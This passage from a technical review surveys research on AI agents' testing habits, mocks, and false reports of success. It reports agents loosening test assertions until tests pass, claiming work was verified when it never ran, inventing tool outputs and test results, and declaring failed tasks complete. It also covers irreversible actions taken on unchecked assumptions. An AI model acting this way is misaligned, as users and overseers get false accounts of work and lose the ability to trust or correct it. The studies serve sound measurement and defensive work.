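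| | Agents | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that changed tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Test commits that added mocks | 3,934 (36%) | 40,966 (26%) |

Some projects need more mocks than others, which may explain part of the difference in the last row. Hora and Robbes therefore also compared agents with other authors in the same repository. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, which the researchers rate as a negligible effect. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, which they rate as a small effect.

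The researchers identified mocks by names in the code, such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 commits, 94 really had added a mock. A commit with one mock counts the same as a commit with twenty, and an agent's work counts as someone else's if the commit doesn't name the agent. The researchers did not check whether the mocks behaved like the components they replaced, so their results show that agents add mocks somewhat more often, but not whether agents' mocks are wrong more often.

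Project instructions may also affect how often agents add mocks. The Home Assistant project, which makes software for controlling household devices, tells agents to mock outside services using realistic data, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that changed its tests added mocks. The browser-use project tells agents to "never mock anything in tests", with an exception for language models. Only five agent commits there added mocks, but two of them did not seem to fall under the exception.

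### Mocks compared with a reference test

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for judging the contents of mocks, with 165 tasks from Java and Python projects. It distinguishes three parts of a test that uses mocks. The mock object replaces the real component. A stub sets how the object responds to a call, for example by returning a value or raising an error. A mock assertion checks how the program used the object, such as how many calls it made.

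For each task, the researchers took a reference test suite, removed these three parts, and had a model or agent write them again. A script then turned every statement into a record. For a stub, the record contains the object, the method, the inputs, the kind of response and the returned value. If P is the share of the agent's records that match the reference, and R (here not a requirement) is the share of the reference's records that the agent reproduced, the score is

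F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The script ignored differences in variable names and treated equivalent commands as the same. The table gives averages for six models working alone and for three agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent).

| | Java, models alone | Java, agents | Python, models alone | Python, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed (%) | 56.2 | 81.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Mock objects (F1, %) | 77.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
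| Stubs (F1, %) | 62.4 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 |
| Mock assertions (F1, %) | 61.6 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 44.6 |

All three agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the averages also reflect differences between models. With DeepSeek alone, 44% of the Java tests passed, compared with 71% to 89% for the agents. But DeepSeek alone did better on the returned values in Python stubs, with an F1 score of 64% compared with an average of 49% for the agents. Running and repairing the tests helped the agents get them to pass but didn't make their stubs more like the reference. Doubling the time limit to ten minutes raised the pass rates further but not the F1 scores.

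The return value was the hardest part of a stub to reproduce. A program's code shows which method it calls and with what inputs, but usually not what the method returns. The error message from a failed test seldom shows this either, so the agent has to invent a value.

Ning and colleagues sorted the errors of DeepSeek alone and of the three agents into ten types.

| Part | Types of error | Example |
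|---|---|---|
| Mock object | No mock for a component; a real object instead of a mock | A test for Apollo, a configuration program, used a real configuration object |
| Stub | No response set; different inputs treated alike; different content returned | The reference returned true for one combination of inputs and false for others, but the agent's stub always returned true |
| Mock assertion | No check; looser check of inputs, number of calls or order of calls; no check that the program waited for a call to finish | The reference required commands in a fixed order, but the agent accepted any order |

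DeepSeek on its own most often made errors in stubs, in about 70% of its cases. The agents most often made errors in assertions, in 67% of cases for Java and 82% for Python. The percentages for DeepSeek on its own are all multiples of one seventh for Java and one sixteenth for Python, so they probably come from very few cases.

In one case from Zipkin, a program for tracing requests, Claude Code loosened an assertion while repairing a test. The reference required exactly two calls to a method. Claude Code first checked for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once" instead of finding the correct number. The test passed, but it would also have passed if the program had called the method a hundred times.

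To measure how such changes affected fault detection, the researchers introduced faults into the programs, such as a repeated or missing call, that the reference assertions could detect. On Java, the agents' passing tests detected 60% to 71% of these faults, while the tests from GPT-5.5 working alone detected 91%.

All these scores measure agreement with a reference test, not with the real component. The researchers removed the real components' code from the agents' workspaces, so the agents could not read how those components behave. A stub counts as an error if its return value differs from the reference, even if the component could well return that value. The real configuration object in the Apollo test also counts as an error, although a real object is better than a mock for checking a domain property. Conversely, if the reference test misrepresented the component, an agent could score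 100% by reproducing the mistake. An F1 score of 49.5% for stubs therefore doesn't mean that half of them misrepresent the component.

### Passing tests on a faulty system

A system in daily use provides more direct evidence that tests and code can share a false assumption. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analyzed 22 failures between April and June 2026 in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to Wu, its owner. Wu developed the system with Claude, which also helped write the analysis. All 22 were *silent failures*, meaning that the system failed for some time while every automatic check reported that it was healthy.

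| Class | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1 | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| Design-assumption mismatches | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | A model turned stored error messages into a report of a crisis at an AI company |
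| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

A design-assumption mismatch occurs when code is consistent with an assumption that is false in production. In one case, a function looked for a registry file in three places, but the installation had put it somewhere else. The function switched to an unfiltered mode and recorded this in a log that nobody read. The tests kept passing during the five days this went on because their files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption.

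Another test suite used a heading format that the production code never generated. All 12 tests passed, but in production the system sent three message windows instead of four. Reading one production file before writing the tests would have shown the difference.

A third program identified the fields in a language model's output by position, which worked only if each item had three lines. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator in place of the title. The program's author had treated an instruction to the model as a fact about its output. Wu now requires such programs to find each field by its label.

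The system had 4,286 tests, but people reading its messages discovered about 70% of the failures. The tests may still have been useful, because the collection leaves out faults that they caught before those faults became silent failures. The collection also covers only one system, and Wu and Claude classified the failures without independent reviewers. It does show that tests can pass for days while the code relies on a false assumption that one look at the production system would have corrected.

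Tests written after a failure worked better. Wu reviewed the first 15 failures and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. The checks added afterwards at least partly blocked the same kind of failure in 13 cases.

### What mocks are good for

Developers have good reasons to use mocks. Hora and Robbes explain that a mock makes a test fast, repeatable and independent of systems that may be slow or unavailable. With a mock, an agent can run its tests dozens of times while fixing a bug without charging a customer's card each time. If a test with a mock fails, the cause is also easier to find, because it cannot be a network fault or a change at another company.

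Mocks can also produce failures that are hard to cause on purpose. The shop's agent cannot easily make the real payment company take the money and then lose the reply, but the mock does this every time.

Ning and colleagues give an example in which a test can find the fault only by checking the calls made to the mock. A payment program may ask a bank up to three times to approve a charge, but it should retry only after a time-out. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A correct program then stops, but a faulty one calls again. Both programs report success, so a test that checks only the result passes either way. A test that also checks for exactly two calls fails for the faulty program. If a bank had no protection against duplicate charges, the third call could charge the customer again.

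These are all tests of the program. A claim about the component still needs evidence from the component itself.

### Finding out what a mock takes for granted

Changing the mock can show which claims need such evidence. Wu tests every new automatic check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect. This exposed tests whose data repeated the code's wrong assumption, and 67 checks that had run no code for months.

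The shop's agent could do the same with its mock by making it add a second charge for a repeated key. The test would fail, showing the agent that its program depends on the duplicate protection. The agent would still have to check on the real service whether that protection works. Changing the mock takes only a moment, but the agent has to think of the property first.

### Tests with the real component

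The most direct remedy is an *integration test*, which runs the program together with the real component. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes XML, a text format for data. The program has to set an object's name before it starts the object. A mock accepts the calls in any order, so a test with a mock passes even if the program never sets the name, whereas the real component raises an error.

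Such tests are harder for a model to write, because it has to create the real objects and call them correctly. When Xu and colleagues gave a model only the code it was supposed to test, the model invented a method for creating the XML writer and forgot to set the name. Their system, IntTestGen, therefore gathers three kinds of information from the project first:

- examples of how existing code creates and uses each component
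- a list of the classes and methods that actually exist
- a model of which method calls may follow one another

The third of these starts from sequences of calls in the project's code and improves as tests run. Let B be the set of pairs (m, m′) for which calling m′ directly after m has caused an error. The probability of choosing m′ after m is then

P(m → m′) = 0 if (m, m′) is in B, and otherwise 1 / k,

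where k is the number of methods that may still follow m. Each pair in B records how the component behaved during a test, so the system learns these domain properties by observation.

On Defects4J, IntTestGen's tests ran 88.8% of the lines in the code under test, compared with 68.8% for PANTA, another system based on a language model. They detected 52.0% of deliberately introduced faults, compared with 38.3% for PANTA. They also ran more lines of the surrounding components, 1,197 per project compared with 819. On a second benchmark of newer and more complex projects, they ran more of the code than PANTA's tests but detected only 0.17 percentage points more faults. Generating the tests took an average of 109 seconds per method on Defects4J and 70 seconds on the newer projects.

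The system uses real components only from the same project, so it could test the shop's program with the shop's own database code but not with the payment company. It also repairs failing tests and keeps only those that pass, so if a test fails because the program misuses a component, the system may rewrite or discard the test that found the fault.

### Recorded responses

When running the real component every time is too slow or expensive, developers can record its responses once and replay them in later tests. The mock then returns the component's actual responses, so nobody has to guess a date format or field name.

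Someone must still be able to run the component to make the recording. Ning and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Spadini and colleagues, in which 83% of tests with mocks replaced components that were hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Another method records a program's calls during normal use, so it cannot help before the program goes live.

A recording also covers only the requests that someone made, so recording ordinary payments would not be enough for the shop. A recording of a time-out followed by a second request, along with the resulting list of charges, would reveal the missing protection. Recordings can also go out of date, because the old responses will keep the tests passing even if the payment company changes its service.

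### Contract tests

A *contract test* checks a program and the service it calls against the same written examples. Each example, or contract, is a request and the response the program relies on. The program's developers build a mock from the contracts and test the program with it. The service's developers send the same requests to the real service and check the responses. If a response differs from the contract, both the contract and the mock are wrong.

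For the shop, the contract would include a test that sends two requests with the same key, then requests the list of charges and checks that it contains exactly one. The mock passes this test and the payment company's service fails it. This reveals the difference between them before the run, even though the program's own tests all pass.

Wu recommends explicit contracts between the scripts in a system. This is easiest when one team or agent controls both sides. For the wrong heading format, the test could have taken its input from the script that writes the headings in production. Any change in the format would then have reached the test too.

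If another company runs the service, the shop may have to run both halves of the contract test itself. It also has to repeat the test regularly, because the company can change the service without notice.

The shop's contract covers only behavior that somebody thought to include, and it leaves out timeouts. If the developers run the contract only against the mock, it provides no more evidence about the service than the documentation they copied it from.

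## Success reported from the plan instead of the result

Probes and contract tests give an agent evidence about a service before a run, but the agent still has to check what happened afterward. It may instead report what it planned. Sometimes it has never run the code. Sometimes it has seen the code finish but hasn't checked what changed, or has checked only the program's own output, such as the payment program's log of 1,000 success replies.

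A report on code that never ran is an example of the fourth form of the error, and a report based only on a finished run or its log is an example of the fifth.

### Unchecked reports in everyday use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes counts of such reports from ordinary work. The two are the same model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards. Before releasing them in June, Anthropic examined 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 (0.3%), it invented key details it had never observed.

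Claude itself searched the transcripts, using one prompt to find unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and another to find mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped similar problems into clusters and reported each cluster's size as a rough guide to its frequency. The true numbers may well be higher, because a reader can recognize a false report only if something in the transcript contradicts it, such as a complaint from the user. If the user discovered the fault a day later, the transcript would look like a success. Anthropic also intended the exercise to illustrate where the model falls short of human researchers, not to measure an error rate.

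In one of the 16 cases, a user asked Claude to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. Claude edited the workflow and checked it offline. It validated how the steps connect, simulated the list of permitted operations, and ran a type check, which looks for mismatched kinds of data without running the program. It should also have run the workflow, and had a skill for doing so, but it didn't. It still told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end" and that "the run should go through". The user ran the workflow immediately, and it failed.

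The offline checks gave evidence about the workflow's structure, so it was fair to predict that "the run should go through", but "Verified end-to-end" was a claim about a run that had not happened.

One of the 41 guesses concerned a change that the user had just launched on a live system and asked Claude to monitor. Claude searched for one type of error, found none, and reported that the release looked healthy. An hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. Meanwhile, 77,000 errors had accumulated under different names. Claude did check the live system, but its search would have found nothing whether the release was healthy or failing in some other way. The shop's agent made a similar mistake when it looked for duplicates on the first page of charges.

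Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has no matching section of counted examples, so we can't compare it with the June counts. In the summary, Anthropic mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, but gives no figure. Even a second set of counts would be hard to compare with the first if the employees' tasks or the model that searched the transcripts had changed.

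Fixed tests are better suited to comparing models. In one, Anthropic gave each model the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are higher than in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which an earlier model had misled the user. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the models overlooked information they already had. Some of these omissions may have been dishonest rather than mistaken.

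### Commands and tool calls that never ran

An agent can also report success based on a run of an earlier version of the program. In another session at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to run a script that translated test prompts into six languages. The translation succeeded. Claude then changed the code and submitted it for review as "verified by tonight's run", although the run had come before the changes. The engineer had to push Claude to run the final code from start to finish.

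In one of the three cases of invented details, Claude reported a result for a test it never ran. While looking for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials, it opened a session to test whether two credentials with the same name would conflict. It did nothing in that session, but wrote in its findings that the system's choice between them was "indeterminate". When the user asked for proof, Claude found that the session contained no events. It admitted that the word "implies we observed nondeterminism, when the truth is we never looked".

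*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often agents report the result of a tool call that never ran. Thirteen agents used simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather, scheduling events and looking up patients. GPT-4o never invented a result, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of its runs and Hermes 3, an open model, in 42.5%. These are minimum figures, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the invented results that a model judge flagged.

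The harness caused much of the problem. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, but if a reply contained a final answer, the harness ended the run without executing the call. The commercial models had 469 runs in which no tool call was executed, and in 462 of them the model had written both a call and a final answer. The user then received the result that the model expected the call to return. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. A harness like Codex's, in which each reply is either a tool call or a final message, would not end a run this way.

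Newer models can also invent results when they lack the tool a task requires. Anthropic tested this with 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database. Mythos 5 avoided inventing output in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. The prompts are unusually difficult because Anthropic selected cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had invented output.

Even coding agents with working tools may finish without using them to test anything. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 200 tasks. In the Integration tasks, the agent had to build software connecting several services, such as an online shop, a customer database and cloud storage. In the Observability tasks, it had to trace a production failure through logs and developers' messages, then repair the code. The researchers used language models, with human oversight, to sort the failures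 by cause.

| Cause of failure | Integration | Observability |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient verification | 52% | 28% |
| Bad understanding of the environment | 22% | – |
| Poor handling of logs and other context | – | 38% |
| Departure from the specification | 14% | – |
| Repeated tool failures and similar problems | – | 18% |
| Execution failure | 12% | 16% |

"Insufficient verification" also includes agents that stalled or ran out of turns, which may not have claimed anything. In the Integration tasks, the 52% includes agents that never ran a test script (20%), skipped a final check (16%), or stalled without making progress (14%). In the Observability tasks, the 28% includes 12% that ran out of turns. Without the stalled and out-of-turns cases, the shares fall to 38% and 16%. Individual models can be much worse. Grok 4 ended 86% of its Observability runs with code edits and no verification.

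Kottamasu and colleagues conclude that success depended mainly on "epistemic discipline", which means distinguishing assumptions from facts and checking the assumptions before acting. In 95% of the successful Integration runs, the agent had queried the outside services to find out what operations they offered, and in 70.5% it had read the configuration files before writing code. Without the same figures for failed runs, these percentages cannot show that the habits led to success.

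### Code that ran without producing the result

In one APEX-SWE task, GPT-5.2 Codex had to find products that were running low and send an email alert. Its script sent the alert and passed five of seven tests, but the alert listed only three of the six low-stock products. An agent that read only the script's output would have seen that the email had been sent. Counting the low-stock products in the shop's records would have shown that the alert left out half of them.

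In another task, GPT-5.1 Codex had to write a report on completed issues in a project-management program. It ignored the tool that would have logged in automatically and sent its own web requests, which the program kept rejecting. After spending more than 60% of its 83 steps on these errors, it produced a script that reported "0 completed issues". The script found no completed issues because it had failed to log in. The agent looking for circuit boards in a nonexistent fridge misread an empty result in much the same way.

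Robot tasks clearly show the difference between an action and its result. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks such as building a house from blocks, inserting a graphics card and finding a fake coin with a balance. Each agent controlled robot arms through 13 interfaces, mostly in simulation. The agent had to decide for itself whether the task was complete, because an episode did not end when it reached the goal. A separate program checked the outcome, but the agent did not see the result of that check.

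In one trial on a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes in a row. It did not check the spacing between them, and it incorrectly declared the task complete.

Bai and colleagues tried to prevent such claims by having a program use the cameras and the robot's sensors to check whether each attempt to grasp or place an object had worked. Its results matched 89% of 149 human-verified labels. The researchers ran 60 episodes with no check, 60 in which the agent received the result of each check, and 60 in which the robot also retried failed actions automatically.

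| | Episodes that failed | Failures the agent declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Result reported to the agent | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Result reported and action retried | 20 | 15 (75%) |

The percentages fall, but the number of false claims hardly changes. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. Even a perfect check on each action would miss some failures, because the task may require a result that no single action produces. For example, a robot can place every domino without dropping it and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over.

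### How often failed runs end in a report of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in existing records of agents' runs. One set came from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Its agents can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests then check the apps' state. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

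This figure covers only two agent designs running older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Advani excluded two other designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the result. Runs that ended in false success often consisted mainly of requests for information, with few or no calls that changed anything. False successes made up 88% of failures with a status on easy tasks and 70% on the hardest ones.

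The 75.8% is a share of failures, not of tasks or of reports. It estimates

P(agent reports success | task failed),

whereas a user who has just received a report of success wants to know

P(task failed | agent reports success).

An agent that always reports success scores 100% on the first measure, however good it is at its tasks. Its score on the second measure equals its failure rate. In Advani's AppWorld data, the two measures are close because the agents failed so often. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. In RUIBench, the agents were much more capable, and the measures diverge.

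| Agents | Failures reported as success | Reports of success that were false |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, two older designs | 75.8% | 71% |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 70.9% | 21.8% |

An agent can declare a larger share of its failures complete and still make fewer false claims. In one comparison by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code either issued one action at a time or wrote short programs that combined several. It declared 71% of its failures complete with single actions and 86% with programs. But it failed less often with programs, so its false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes.

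Advani's other set of records covers newer models on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's last message falsely claimed that it had completed an action, such as issuing a refund. Advani identified these messages by phrases such as "has been processed", and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Before its false claims, Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote at length about why the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

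False success also varied by type of task, making up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks. In telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, and so might catch a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani is cautious about this explanation because telecom was the only type of task with this feature, and it differs from the others in other ways. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) also reports mismatches between agents' claims and their actions in routine office tasks.

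### Why a model judge may believe the report

Companies often use a second language model to judge whether an agent has completed its task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of τ²-bench runs. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

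No judge scored higher than 0.64. Telling the judges to work through a checklist or go through the run turn by turn made little difference. Sonnet scored 0.63 even when it also had the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, so missing information does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

Advani proposes that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. To test this, Advani compared false successes with *honest failures*, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. Both kinds of run had failed, so a good judge should score them about equally. Instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually gave the honest agent the higher failure score.

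The closing message cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Advani removed it, Sonnet's score on the original test rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly.

Advani also reports that judges did no better on AppWorld, with a top score of 0.54. This result is hard to interpret because that test compared false successes only with honest failures, so a perfect judge would have marked every run as a failure and scored 0.5.

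A simple classifier based on word and phrase frequencies scored 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it was not trained on. If it selected 10% of runs for a person to review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the selected runs would be false alarms. Like the judges, it uses the record of the run and not the database. It also depends on the vocabulary of a particular business. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell below 0.7.

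People make the same mistake when they lack the evidence. Three annotators in Gurram's study judged answers against short task descriptions, without the correct tool results. They disagreed with an automatic check of the tool calls in 18 cases, and in 8 of those they had accepted a plausible answer from an agent that never ran a tool.

A judge that can see the state of the environment is more likely to catch a false claim. Bai and colleagues took false claims from 23 of the robot tasks and gave a fresh judge only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent, without the run's history. These results suggest that the agents often had the evidence they needed and failed to use it. The percentages don't measure the judge's overall accuracy,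 since a judge that rejected every claim would score 100%.

Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without another observation before finishing, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. The fresh judge may have succeeded because it had only the images and no plan to report from. Advani's judges, by contrast, usually had a transcript full of the agent's statements about what it was doing. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results may have other causes.

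### The same task with and without a postcondition check

A controlled experiment can show more directly whether reading the final state helps. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, starts from a time-out like those in the payment run. Let s_commit be the state in which the service completed the action, s_no-commit the state in which it did not, and O(s) what the agent observes in state s. If

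O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit),

then no amount of reasoning about the observation can reliably tell the agent which state it is in. If the right next step differs between the two states, the agent can only guess.

Wang describes two remedies. The service can make the same next step safe in both states, as the payment company promises for repeated keys. Or it can let the agent read the actual state, so the agent can check the postcondition.

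To test the second remedy, Wang compared pairs of runs with the same task, starting state, model and deliberately introduced fault. The fault was a false reply from the service, which reported either success when the requested change had not happened or failure when it had. The agent could obtain evidence of the actual state in only one run of each pair. Wang then checked the agent's final claim in each run against the stored state, counting false reports of both success and failure.

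Across 144 pairs, the check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 0.2778, or about 28 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 18 to 38 points. The effect differed greatly between the three models:

| Model | Reduction in incorrect claims (percentage points) | Fewer incorrect claims in 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

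GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but gained nothing from the check because its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid these incorrect claims. Such caution protects the user from a false report but doesn't supply the missing information. After a misleading reply, an agent that can't read the state can honestly report only that it doesn't know whether the change happened.

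In a smaller test with 27 pairs, the service carried out only part of a request but its reply overstated what it had done. The check improved the accuracy of final claims by 52 points. Wang introduced all these faults on purpose, so the results show how much a check helps when a reply is wrong but not how often that happens in practice.

The check also has to cover the whole requirement. If the shop's agent had asked the payment company whether each order had been paid, it would have received 1,000 correct confirmations and still missed the 30 duplicates.

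## When an agent may act on an unchecked description

An agent cannot test every statement it relies on. The shop's agent needed to know how the payment company treats repeated keys, but it also assumed that the company would charge in dollars and pay the money into the shop's account. Documents are also often right. In Shi and colleagues' survey of MCP tools, about 87% of descriptions matched the code. An agent therefore needs a way to decide which unchecked statements it may act on.

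### Three ways to license an act

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard from the linguistics of presupposition, the study of what sentences take for granted. A user who asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation matches the name. A user can also state such a claim outright, as when asking the agent to delete a folder and adding that it is empty.

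Let Π(u) be the claims that an instruction u relies on. Let σ be the set of states of the environment that could have produced everything the agent has observed so far. A claim φ is also a set of states, the ones in which it is true. The evidence then leaves each claim in one of three conditions:

- *Settled*: σ ⊆ φ, so the claim is true in every state that is still possible.
- *Refuted*: σ ∩ φ = ∅, so it is true in none of them.
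- *Open*: it is true in some and false in others.

An act a is *licensed* if

∀φ ∈ Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

Q contains the claims that the agent has asked the user about as open questions. V contains the claims in Q for which the user then either decided the question in favor of the act or explicitly authorized the act anyway. D contains the claims that the agent has told the user about while someone can still undo the act. The agent must have seen that the claim holds, received an answer about it, or disclosed its doubt in time.

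Suppose the airline has two reservations for Sophia Silva, FR-5113 and FR-5832. The agent's search returns FR-5113 and the line "total_matches: 2", which rules out the claim that only one reservation fits. The agent can open the second reservation, which will help if the user has mentioned a date or destination. If both fit equally well, it has to ask which one the user means. If the airline can reverse a cancellation, the agent may also cancel FR-5113 and immediately tell the user about the other match.

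Now suppose the search always stops at the first match and returns only FR-5113. The agent can't tell from this result whether other reservations match, so the claim is open. That would be true even if FR-5113 were the only match, so an agent with such a search would have to ask every time.

An answer or a disclosure makes the act acceptable, but the agent still hasn't checked the environment. For instance, the shop's owner doesn't know how the payment company handles repeated keys. The owner could only authorize the run despite the doubt, and the 30 customers would still pay twice.

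### What agents did with a second match

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like the reservation example, each with an irreversible action. They gave the tasks to 36 earlier agents and, in selected conditions, to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents' instructions described only their role. No user was available to answer questions, so whenever two records matched, the right response was not to act.

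| What the search returned | Claim that one record fits | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | Settled | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no warning | Open | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | Open | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | Open | 79% | 3–14% |
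| One of two, with the total | Refuted | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | Refuted | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the total when the researchers asked about it separately, but many acted anyway. They rarely acted in runs where they opened the second record, but did so in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't. The newest models opened it every time. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%.

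The newest models still acted when nothing indicated that a second record matched. More careful reasoning could not have helped. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent may read looks the same whether one record matches or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases until it asks a question. A stricter prompt makes the agent hesitate more, but by the same amount in both cases.

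The remedy is then a better search. Zhao and colleagues tested several better searches in the retail part of τ-bench, where the search for a customer by name and zip code returns only the first match. This limit never matters in the original tasks, because no two customers share both a name and a zip code. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned that customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

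Returning both customers reduced these mistakes, but agents then revealed the other customer's data in about a third of conversations. The best design required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. When users knew their street, this design prevented both the mistakes and the disclosures, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer.

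What the user says also affects whether agents check the record. In another set of tasks, the user might ask the agent to deactivate someone's account when the record showed that the person still had a project. Among 27 earlier agents, the share that acted was 67% when the user said nothing about projects and 28% when the user wrongly said there were none. The false claim apparently prompted the agents to compare it with the record. But when the user wrongly said there was only one matching reservation, the share that acted rose from 65% to 78%. The agents tended to check claims about a record they had already opened and accept claims about one they had not.

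Of the 12 agents that acted despite seeing a total of two matches, 11 told the user about the second match in no more than half of those runs. When the researchers gave 13 agents a tool for undoing the action, those that had held back acted more often.

### When a probe is worth its cost

Zhao and colleagues' standard requires an agent to look or ask however unlikely the mistake is. A cost rule lets it skip checks that are not worth making. Let p be the chance that a description is wrong, d the chance that a probe reveals the error if there is one, L the loss that the agent would then avoid, and c the cost of the probe. Without a probe, the expected loss is pL. With one, the agent pays c and still suffers the loss if the probe misses the error, for a total of c + p(1 − d)L. Probing is cheaper when

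p × d × L > c.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to free up disk space. Its instructions describe a folder as unused, and the agent estimates a 2% chance that the description is wrong. If it is wrong, searching for programs that use the folder would reveal the error 90% of the time. The search would cost $0.50 in computing and delay. On one computer, deletion is permanent, and recreating the files would cost $5,000. On another, deleted files stay in a trash folder for 30 days, and restoring them would take $20 worth of somebody's time.

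| | Permanent deletion | Deletion to the trash folder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving, p × d × L | 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90 | 0.02 × 0.9 × $20 = $0.36 |
| Cost of the search | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Decision | Search first | Delete without searching |
| Lowest p that justifies the search | 0.011% | 2.8% |

The second decision depends on someone noticing the missing files within 30 days. If nobody does, the loss is $5,000. Even a 1 in 640 chance of this raises the average loss from $20 to about $27.80, which is enough to justify the search. Telling the user about the deletion reduces that chance, which is why the licensing standard requires disclosure as well as an undo function.

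Checking a statement also prevents more losses if the agent will rely on it repeatedly. If a tool's description is false, one probe could prevent the same loss in each of 100 tasks. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) applies this idea by calling tools once, before the first task, and showing agents the output.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether agents weigh such tradeoffs. An agent had to load a data file without knowing its column separator, its quotation mark, or whether to skip a header row. The file's name gave imperfect clues. The agent could test one of these properties or run its code and see what happened. Each test or run reduced the reward for a correct answer, by amounts that varied between tasks.

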